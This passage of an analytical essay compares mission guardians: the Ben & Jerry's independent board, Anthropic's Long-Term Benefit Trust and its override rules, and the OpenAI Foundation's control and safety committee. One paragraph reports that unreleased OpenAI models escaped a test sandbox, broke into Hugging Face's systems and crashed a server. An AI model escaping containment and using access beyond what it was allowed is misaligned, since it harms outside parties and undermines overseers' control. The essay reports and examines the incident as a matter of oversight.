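The company presented the changes as ordinary good governance, in line with Magnum's own rules and standard corporate codes. Senf told The Shelby Report (2025) that they would increase transparency and accountability and help the mission last. Cohen countered that Magnum claimed to be future-proofing the board "when they're actually dismantling it" (CFO Brew, *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry's board*, 2026).

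Separately, Magnum accused Mittal of serious misconduct, and in September 2026 it filed counterclaims alleging that she had bullied colleagues, put friends on the board ahead of independent candidates and steered about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called the allegations character assassination over her advocacy for Palestinian rights, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing for defamation, and no court has decided who is right.

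The agreement handled this kind of accusation badly. Mittal could be removed only if a majority of the independent directors, four of the six, requested it. Colleagues she had helped to choose could therefore protect her indefinitely even if the charges were true, and she had no neutral forum in which to clear her name of false charges before losing the seat. A clause sending misconduct charges to an outside arbitrator would have served both sides better and left Magnum with a weaker excuse for changing the rules.

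### When a term limit is a dismissal

Mittal had served for 18 years, and there are good reasons to limit directors to nine. Britain's corporate governance code treats longer service as a sign that a director may have lost independence, and a board that elects its own successors particularly needs turnover.

At Ben & Jerry's, the tenure limit removed long-serving directors who were among the owner's firmest opponents, although such limits are usually adopted because directors grow too close to management over time.

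The rule worked as a dismissal because it counted past service and because the party being overseen adopted it during a lawsuit, when that party knew exactly whom the rule would disqualify. A limit that counted only future service would have allowed Mittal to stay until late 2034, which is far too long. A fairer version might have given the three long-serving directors staggered final terms of one to three years. The independent directors would then have elected their replacements, as the 2000 agreement intended.

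The term limit alone would not have given Magnum control of the board, because the three remaining independent directors could have elected three more who agreed with them. Emptying the independent seats also required the code of conduct and the refusal to seat Miller. A code of conduct can be as harmless as a term limit. Directors had previously had to follow Unilever's code, and Magnum described its own as a continuation. But when an owner both writes the code and judges breaches of it, signing can let the owner remove a director it otherwise could not, on grounds it created.

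This was possible because the agreement protected directors against removal, but the bylaws, which Magnum amended, determined who was eligible to serve. The parties are now litigating whether disqualification counts as removal. A drafter can close this gap by requiring the other independent members' consent before any change to eligibility, terms or required undertakings applies to a sitting member.

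### Who can enforce the promise

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that Magnum said the ruling showed the former directors never had that right. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed settlement payments in their own names.

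The ruling exposes a weakness in the agreement. Ben & Jerry's itself was a party to it, but its chief executive answers to Magnum and is unlikely to sue it. A promise to an oversight body is worth much less if only a subsidiary of the company being overseen can enforce all of it.

Five days later the company announced three new independent directors: Nora Benavidez, a civil rights lawyer; Michael McAfee, who runs the research institute PolicyLink; and Eva Schulte, who heads an environmental group. ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry's appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance* reports that the company found them with a recruitment agency. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had added them improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.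 Under that 2000 agreement, sitting independent directors were supposed to elect new ones, but by Magnum's account there were none left. Nothing in the new directors' careers suggests they will be docile, and they may still oppose Magnum.

Brady (2026) reports in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that the lawsuit was continuing at the start of December and that the brand's sales had grown by about 9% that year. The foundation said it would close by the end of the year for lack of funding, an account that Magnum called a "mischaracterization". If the former directors win on eligibility, the court will probably also have to decide what happens to the three people now in the seats.

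### Do mission guardians backfire?

Fried and Reiter argue from this history that people appointed to guard a company's mission may do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect them to do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all press for profit. In Fried and Reiter's view, guardians who answer to nobody can cost investors a great deal and still end up with the opposite of what they wanted, an outcome they call "double trouble". They count OpenAI's 2023 board as a second example, and consider Anthropic's trust safer because investors can override it.

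Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. This is a reason to check his argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians can override investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with profit, and one of them, Anthropic, has not had a comparable crisis. They leave out companies such as Patagonia, which has no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundation wants much the same things as its shareholders. Those exclusions are reasonable, but the remaining evidence is two failures, one of which came after two decades without an open conflict. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely.

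The claim that the Ben & Jerry's directors achieved the opposite of their aim is partly right. They wanted the ice cream out of the territories, and Zinger can now sell it there for as long as he likes. But without the board, Unilever would presumably have kept renewing his licence, and the ice cream would have stayed on sale. The directors lost their say over future renewals, which is a smaller defeat than the paper suggests. They also won promises from Unilever worth about $25 million for causes they supported, although they say it has not paid all of it.

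Fried and Reiter call the Ben & Jerry's board "fully insulated" from investors. The description is odd, because the company's owner sold the disputed business, replaced the chief executive, cut off the charity's funding and finally rewrote the rules on who could serve on the board. The directors had enough power to start a conflict with the owner but not to win it. Fried and Reiter reply that everyone, including Unilever, treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years, and that the damage happened in that time. This is fair, but the same facts support two opposite remedies. One is an override that would have ended the conflict sooner, and the other is a set of protections that would have stopped Unilever from bypassing the board.

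Nobody has worked out what would have happened without the board. Fried and Reiter count the costs after 2021 but do not estimate what the board was worth in the two decades before. The board may have saved a factory, and it says it also resisted cheaper ingredients. Some customers presumably bought the ice cream because of its politics, in which case the board also earned Unilever money. A full account would weigh these gains against the losses and compare the result with what a board with no power to resist its owner would have let through.

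Fried and Reiter's thesis is more persuasive about vague missions. They argue that the directors strayed from a historical mission of sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to certain farming methods, and that the articles of incorporation required the mission to be "nonpartisan". But the articles also refer to injustices in "international communities", and the directors point out that the company campaigned over the Gulf War before Unilever bought it. Both readings are plausible, and a board that elects its own members can choose between them. An AI safety committee that decides whether a model has passed specified tests would have much less room to redefine its purpose than one told to ensure that AI benefits humanity.

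## Anthropic's trust and the power to override it

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust guards the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", a mission at least as broad as that of the Ben & Jerry's board. Unilever and Magnum had to work around a promise to leave the independent directors alone. Anthropic never made such a promise, and from the start a large enough majority of its stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company's stock market listing in November 2026 changed who holds that power.

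### How trustees gain and lose their seats

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the rules they helped draft in 2023 as the company's outside lawyers. The trust is a purpose trust, which pursues an aim instead of serving named beneficiaries. It has five voting trustees. The company chose the first five, and the trustees in office choose their successors. Before appointing anyone, they must consult the directors and the chief executive and consider their views, but the rule gives neither a veto.

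According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the trustees currently appoint new trustees by majority vote after giving advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. The notice gives the committee a chance to object to a candidate in private, so its membership matters. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts companies that another party controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. The trust's own power therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee that receives advance notice of new trustees.

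Trustees serve one-year terms and can serve any number of them. Morley and colleagues explain the short term as a way to make trustees reassess one another often. It also lets three trustees who agree drop the other two within a year without alleging misconduct. Morley and colleagues mention no right for the company to dismiss a trustee mid-term.

The company can sue to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the governance of AI companies, at first suspected that this power made the trust easy to subvert. In a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he later reported being advised that the power is normal under Delaware law and matters only if the trustees break the rules. He had not verified the advice, but it fits the usual purpose of such clauses, which is to let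 somebody sue when a trust has no beneficiaries to do so.

Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the job influenced him as a trustee. But the other trustees now know that they can move straight into a senior post at the company, and the one-year term gives them little security if they want such a post but need to oppose management.

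When Anthropic filed the final prospectus, one trustee seat was empty. The four sitting trustees were Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. With four trustees, a vote can tie, and a tied vote appoints neither a trustee nor a director.

### From one director to a majority

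The trust elects directors through its Class T stock. In 2023 it could choose one of the five directors. Stein-Perlman (2024) obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and found, as reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that the number would rise to two in July 2024 and three that November. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

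The trust was slow to use these rights. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of Jay Kreps, a software executive, until May 2024. The trust's appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had named Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. This was within the four years that the company had promised in 2023, but about 17 months after the charter was due to let the trust choose most of the board.

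Because the trust alone holds Class T stock, it can generally replace the directors it elects as soon as a majority of trustees agrees. It has no direct say over products. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the company's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. A Wall Street Journal report that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) said the trust could block important decisions. The trustees would apparently have to do this by persuading the directors or electing others.

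They can only do so if they hear about a decision in time. The 2024 charter required the company to give the trust five calendar days' notice before it sold or transferred stock carrying half or more of the total votes. By October 2026 the trust was also entitled to notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable AI model. If the company announced a transfer on a Monday, three trustees would have until Saturday to agree to oppose it and, if their directors supported it, to find replacements and get them to a board meeting. That is feasible if they already have a list of candidates, but very hard otherwise.

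Stein-Perlman would have preferred notice for transfers of 2% of the votes, although he admitted he did not know how much that would burden the company. The lower threshold would require notice during a gradual sale. With a 50% threshold, a company could transfer 10% at a time and never give notice, unless the charter requires the transfers to be added together.

The trustees can also request any information or resources they reasonably need for their work. The company may refuse, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid effort far out of proportion to the benefit. Those exceptions are sensible, but the company being overseen is the first to decide whether they apply, and a trustee with a one-year term may not want to spend it arguing over documents.

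### The vacant board seat

Kreps left the board in May 2026, only weeks after the trust's appointees had become a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, pointed out that this left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. A pseudonymous forum writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, matched the directors to the seats in the charter that applied before the listing:

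| Who elects | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trust (4 seats) | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| Common stockholders (2 seats) | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Holders of voting preferred stock (1 seat) | Yasmin Razavi |

Suppose management asks the board to approve a new model, and the trust's directors think the safety tests are inadequate. If all four are present, they can block it by four votes to three. If one of their seats is empty, the vote is three to three. Under this charter the chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei could approve the model, whereas on most boards a tied motion fails and the three could still stop the release. He would lose the tie-breaking vote only if he left the board or had a conflict of interest in the matter.

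The casting vote therefore makes a single vacancy unusually damaging to the trust. The trust's directors might still prevent a decision by staying away. If the quorum counts all seven seats, four directors have to attend, so the other three could not meet on their own. But staying away would stop ordinary business too. Directors also don't have to vote with the group that elected them. Razavi might side with the trust's directors, or one of them might side with management.

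No opponent of the trust forced Kreps out, and the trust has the main say in filling his seat. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, which could slow the appointment if that is the vacant one. The seat was still open on 7 October, more than four months after Kreps left, and apparently remained so at the start of December. Companies commonly take months to recruit a director, but this delay has left the trust without the majority it waited almost three years to get.

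### Five classes of stock

Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November 2026. It had sold 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public at $83 each, Anthropic (2026) announced. The new structure divides money and votes among five classes of common stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
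| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Class F always carries 50.1% of that vote, however much stock the company sells, so the founders can fill all three seats even if every other shareholder objects. Anthropic created a board seat for investors in 2023 to give them a direct voice, and voting preferred stockholders were still electing one director, Razavi, in October 2026. Investors no longer have a director whom they elect separately. The listing did not change the trust's four seats, but it made the founders' control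 of the other three more secure.

Dina (2026) reported in September, in *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’*, that each founder owned about 2% of the company. The seven founders would therefore hold about 14% of the equity but just over half the general votes. Amazon and Google together own about 28% and have no general votes. The company reasons that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

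The founders' wealth and votes are now largely separate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which they could do without losing any of the 50.1%. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that two charities have given the chief executive irrevocable proxies, so he can also vote shares he does not own.

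The founders vote their special share as a group, by majority of those still in the group, which means four votes if all seven remain. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders vote 60% in favour of a proposal, the founders' votes also split 60 to 40, and the proposal gets 60% overall. Public shareholders therefore have real influence over general votes mainly when the founders cannot reach a majority.

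### When Class F or Class T ends

Class F disappears once the founders' group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If only three remain, two of them would be a majority and would direct more than half of Anthropic's general vote.

After Class F ends, Class A holders will elect the three other directors. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms would slow a hostile buyer, but even a buyer who owned every Class A share could choose only three directors while the trust keeps its four seats. The delay would matter much more if the trust lost those seats. Staggering could also hamper the trust, because Delaware's default rule protects directors with staggered terms from removal without cause. To keep control over its appointees, the trust needs an express removal right in the charter.

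Class T has no expiry date. Before the listing, the company could convert it into ordinary stock only with the trust's agreement and a supermajority of several other classes, according to loops. If Class T ended while Class F still existed, the trust would have no reserved board seats, and the founders would presumably elect the entire board.

Anthropic has planned for the possibility that Class T ends or passes to someone not bound by its mission. If that happened, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but this is a much weaker safeguard than the trust because it does not stop anyone from replacing the directors.

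### The override rules of 2023

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. After that, the trustees would have been choosing the people whose consent they needed. The third way was the override, which let a supermajority of stockholders make a change without the trustees' agreement.

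Anthropic said in 2023 that the required supermajorities would rise as the trust's power grew, since the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. It gave no figures. Stein-Perlman found them in the charter, which set two alternative tests for changing its provisions on the trust:

| Test | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes: founders' voting stock | Majority | 75% |
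| Separate votes: Series A (early investors) | Majority | 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Or one combined vote | 75% | 85% |

Either the combined vote alone or all of the separate votes together were sufficient. Neither test counted Class T or non-voting stock. The trust's final increase in seats was due eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or in May 2027, whichever came first. The higher thresholds applied a year after that increase.

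The new thresholds made a change easier to block. If the seven founders held equal amounts, a majority in the founders' vote required four of them, but 75% required six, so any two could defeat the separate votes. In the combined vote, holders of slightly more than 15% could now block a change, down from slightly more than 25%. Amazon's and Google's non-voting stock did not count for either side.

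However, amending those parts of the charter also required the votes of at least 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of its directors would have had to agree. If the rule still applied after the board grew to seven, an amendment would have needed six votes, including at least three of the trust's four directors. The trust could also replace a director who was about to vote for an amendment it opposed. So the charter's thresholds did not let stockholders override the trust on their own.

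This helps explain why loops found no override in the charter of autumn 2026. The mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. Two years earlier, Stein-Perlman had written that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from that agreement. Anthropic published the trust's and the founders' agreements with its registration statement on 26 October 2026. Until then, the company had for more than three years presented the trust as a check on itself while outsiders could not read the rules for undoing it.

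### Who can override the trust now

The three separate votes of 2023 must have changed with the listing, because two of them belonged to preferred stock and the listed company has only common stock. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement, the prominent AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Other accounts of the filing support him. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' stock would provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes Class E as voting on specified protections. Lichtenberg reports that the filing warns Class A investors that their votes will generally not affect the result. That warning would make little sense if they could dissolve the trust by themselves. The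 best-supported answer is that the founders and employees can jointly override the trust, but outside investors cannot do it alone.

On that reading, the smallest coalition is four of the seven founders plus enough employees to carry the Class E vote. Either group can block the other. Once only three founders are left, the coalition needs just two of them, along with the employees.

Some accounts still cite an 85% threshold. If 85% of the general vote were required at the listed company, the founders' special share would supply 50.1 points. They would need another 34.9 of the 49.9 points that belong to Class A, or about 70% of all Class A shares. Shareholders who didn't vote would in effect count against the change. The founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, more than the company sold in the offering, so part of that 70% would be their own.

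| Rule | Smallest coalition | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Private company from November 2025, combined vote | 85% of general votes | Holders of just over 15% |
| Listed company, as Mowshowitz reads the filing | Four of seven founders, with the employees | A majority of founders, or the employees |
| Listed company, if 85% of general votes were the test | Four of seven founders, with about 70% of Class A | A majority of founders, or holders of just over 30% of Class A |

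Both versions for the listed company require the founders' support, because all the Class A shares together fall far short of 85%. The headline of Gioino's 2026 article, about a safety mission that Wall Street can veto, therefore fits the old rules better than the new ones. The people who run Anthropic are now one of two parties whose consent is needed to change the body that oversees them.

Overriding the trust also requires the employees' support, and it is hard to predict whether they would give it. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board, and many of them had a valuable share sale pending. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, but their ordinary shares would lose value too if the trust's directors held back a profitable model. They might also trust founders they work with every day over trustees they have never met.

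Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. This stops competitors' staff from voting on Anthropic's governance, which is a good reason for the rule. But someone who resigns in protest and joins another AI developer also loses the vote, so the remaining voters are likely to be more sympathetic to management.

### The case for an override

Fried and Reiter, who studied the Ben & Jerry's board, think an override keeps guardians moderate. Trustees who know others can overrule them have a reason to avoid extreme positions, explain their decisions and settle disputes early. A high threshold preserves some independence, because stockholders will rarely unite over an ordinary disagreement. Getting 85% of the votes to abolish the trust would be difficult if the trust's directors had delayed a product by a month, but it might not be if they had tried to close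 the company without a convincing reason.

Morley and colleagues also defend the override as a failsafe that protects stockholders in an untested arrangement. Trustees might elect directors who dismiss a chief executive on evidence that later proves wrong, or become so divided that they elect nobody.

These arguments were written for an override that investors could use. An investor protecting a large stake has a reason to restrain reckless trustees and executives alike. At the listed company, outside investors cannot restrain either group without the founders. The founders may well be better judges of AI risk than a pension fund, and their pledges to give away most of their shares weaken their financial motives. But an override that executives share moderates trustees differently, by encouraging them to stay within what management will accept.

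### The case against it

Stein-Perlman worried that the trust might be powerless in practice. He found no major flaw in the charter and counted that slightly in Anthropic's favour, but he thought its strength depended on who controlled each kind of stock and how that could change. The listing has shown why this matters, since issuing a single new share to the founders gave them a majority of the general vote.

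An override can weaken a trust even if nobody uses it. Trustees who expect to be overridden may elect directors whom the founders like, or avoid a dispute. Many years without an override would therefore be poor evidence that the trust is free to act.

The threshold also measures how many people object to a decision, not whether it is wrong. Suppose the trust's directors want to hold back a model for a year because tests suggest it could help cause a catastrophe. The shareholders and staff would bear most of the cost of waiting, while most of the people at risk would have no vote. Nearly everyone who can override the delay might therefore oppose it, even if it is justified. A supermajority is easiest to assemble against decisions that cost the voters a lot, and Anthropic created the trust for such decisions.

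Mowshowitz is concerned instead that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. He expects the founders to largely run Anthropic while Class F lasts, and the trust to take over once enough of them leave. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston similarly thought the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI, although he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book about that danger.

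The criticism of the trustees' backgrounds has some merit, since Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first five trustees, left in 2024. It is not decisive, because the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and they can ask the company for technical help. But trustees who cannot judge a safety dispute for themselves will probably rely on the executives' account of it, in which case the founders may never need the override.

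### How much the override takes away

The coalition that can apparently override Anthropic's trust closely resembles the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening to leave, despite having no legal power over the board. Anthropic's founders and employees could make the same threat even if the trust agreement could not be amended. To that extent, their override weakens the trust less than an investors' override would, because it confirms a power they already have.

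A formal vote could also be less destructive than a revolt. Employees could reject the trust's decision without planning to move to a competitor, and the trustees could publish their reasons before anyone voted. If the founders wanted to dissolve the trust over a safety dispute but most employees thought the trustees were right, the employees could vote to keep it without having to resign.

But OpenAI's employees had to sign a threat to quit, while Anthropic's would risk very little by voting with the founders, so they might do it over a smaller dispute and on weaker evidence. The trust's protection then depends on whether employees have heard the trustees' side, and the founders can speak to employees every day.

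## The OpenAI Foundation, overlapping boards and enforcement by attorneys general

Since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds the models. No vote of shareholders or staff can end that control, so OpenAI has no counterpart to the override at Anthropic. But the Foundation's directors can give up control, and nearly all of them also sit on the board they are supposed to oversee. The main outside check is the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated the terms of the structure.

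In December 2024 OpenAI planned a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would be a large shareholder without control. The plan needed the consent of both attorneys general, because the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California. Fried and Reiter recount that in May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped the part that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The revised restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, with conditions set by each state.

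The Foundation received 26% of the company's shares. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation's control comes from a separate class, Class N stock. A single Class N share gives it a majority of votes in director elections, according to Fried and Reiter's reading of the company's certificate of incorporation. The Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose every director.

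### Who can remove a company director

The memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General (2025) and the Foundation gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. The same sentence gives the board "the power and authority" to remove them, but omits the word "sole", and the certificate lets other shareholders remove directors too.

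Fried and Reiter found that shareholders other than the Foundation can remove directors with two-thirds of their combined votes, up to one-third of the full board in any 12 months. At the October 2025 holdings, these shareholders owned 74% of the company, so if votes follow ownership, a removal needed about 49% of all votes. Microsoft had more than a third of the eligible votes and could block any such removal. To remove a director, it needed the support of nearly half of the other eligible shares.

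Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group campaigning to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, describes the rule as requiring a two-thirds vote of all shareholders to remove a director. On that reading, the Foundation's shares would also count, so the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes.

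Fried and Reiter think the shareholders' power to remove directors has "little bite" because the Foundation can fill a vacated seat immediately. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that shareholders could use it against directors who put the mission first. Shareholders cannot build a majority through removals, since they never choose the replacements. But they could remove a single outspoken director, and the replacement would know that the previous director had been removed for speaking out.

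### Giving up the Class N stock

The Foundation controls the company only while it holds Class N stock. The California memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up that stock and sets no special majority for the decision. If the board decides by ordinary majority, six of its current 11 directors could end nonprofit control of OpenAI.

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights. Surrendering the Class N stock is not explicitly listed, but it would almost certainly count as a change of control. The notice must include all the material facts, and an incomplete notice does not start the 21-day period.

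Notice does not give an attorney general a veto, however. An attorney general who objects has three weeks to change the directors' minds or go to court, and would probably argue there that the directors had breached their duty to the mission.

The company also needs the Foundation's written consent for some decisions, including selling material assets, issuing new Class N shares and changing the charter or bylaws in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm. It needs consent too for issuing new stock that votes on directors, unless it issues ordinary Class B shares to pay for an acquisition. So the sellers of an acquired business could, without the Foundation's consent, join the shareholders who can remove directors.

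### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee that September, when the board set out the committee's powers in a written consent that OpenAI has not published.

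Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Inside Philanthropy lists Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone as committee members. D'Angelo is the only director who kept his seat through the 2023 dispute, and Nakasone is a former head of the National Security Agency. Both are also company directors. The chair is not allowed to be a company director, but he can attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

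The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or stop its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had objected. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging, but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee used its powers. Without those details, it is hard to know whether the committee has ever held back a model that management badly wanted to release.

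It is also unclear whether a deadlocked or empty committee would block a release or let it through. The California memorandum gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions, which suggests that a release could not go ahead without its approval. But the memorandum also gives the committee authority to halt releases, which suggests that a release would go ahead unless the committee acted. A contract between the company and the Foundation presumably settles this, but it is not public.

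The Foundation's board can presumably change the safety committee's members, since the committee is part of the board. The two states' terms require the committee's chair to remain separate from the company, but they don't protect Kolter from being replaced as chair. California is entitled to advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, though the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. OpenAI only has to send a copy of any amendments to the contract "promptly", which could be after they take effect.

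The committee's hardest case so far involved unreleased OpenAI models. In July 2026 the company disclosed that the models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed cyber tests three days later.

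The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so these decisions fell within it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee's part-time members oversee the company. Under the California memorandum, the company must provide the Foundation with reasonable staff and resources free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. But most members of that board are also directors of the company, which would have to pay for the help.

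### The same people on two boards

The published appointments give the following picture.

| | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation directors | 8 | 11 |
| Company directors | 7 | 9 |
| People on both boards | 7 | 9 |
| On the Foundation's board only | Kolter | Kolter and Paul Christiano |

The Foundation's directors still choose one another. If a simple majority can still remove a director, as the 2016 bylaws allowed, six of the 11 could remove the other five and then replace the company's entire board without waiting for any term to end.

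OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". This reason has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know its models and plans better than people who read quarterly summaries, and two separate boards might give the staff conflicting instructions.

But the overlap makes the Foundation's power to remove company directors much less useful. If the company's board approved a reckless release, nine of the 11 people who could remove the directors would be those same directors. Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors are loyal mainly to the company, nonprofit control is "effectively meaningless" and the Class N stock mostly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

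Fried and Reiter draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same overlap. In their view, people with a duty to humanity run the company directly, and investors cannot restrain them. Which danger is greater depends on which role the directors take more seriously.

The available evidence is thin but points towards Not For Private Gain's concern. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than it seems to. The two formal delays are evidence against the concern.

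On safety questions, both boards have the same legal duty to the mission. The conflict is sharper in matters such as lobbying, where only company directors may weigh profit against the mission. Even on safety, the Foundation has a financial reason to favour speed, because it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The few separate directors matter in a vote to dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, found that the company's October 2025 bylaws require two-thirds of its non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. With eight non-employee directors, dismissal takes six votes, so any three can block it.

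The Foundation could get around this. Assuming its board acts by majority, six of its 11 directors could remove the company directors protecting the chief executive. If Kolter and Christiano were among the six, only four of the eight non-employee company directors would have to agree.

### The deadline for a second separate director

Within a year of the restructuring, both states required the Foundation to have a second director who does not sit on the company's board. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not yet named one. The Foundation had instead increased the overlap in July by adding two bankers to both boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain objected that both men run companies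 that are significant OpenAI customers.

Days later, on 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. The Foundation presented his appointment as building on its commitments to the attorneys general.

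The appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition, about seven weeks early. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must not serve on the company's board. California's condition is less clear. It requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify. OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board.

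An attorney general who pressed this point would gain little. Moving one director off the company's board and leaving Christiano out would have produced an overlap of eight out of ten instead of nine out of 11. Christiano knows far more about AI safety than most of the directors who might have moved. He remains a senior adviser at the federal government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

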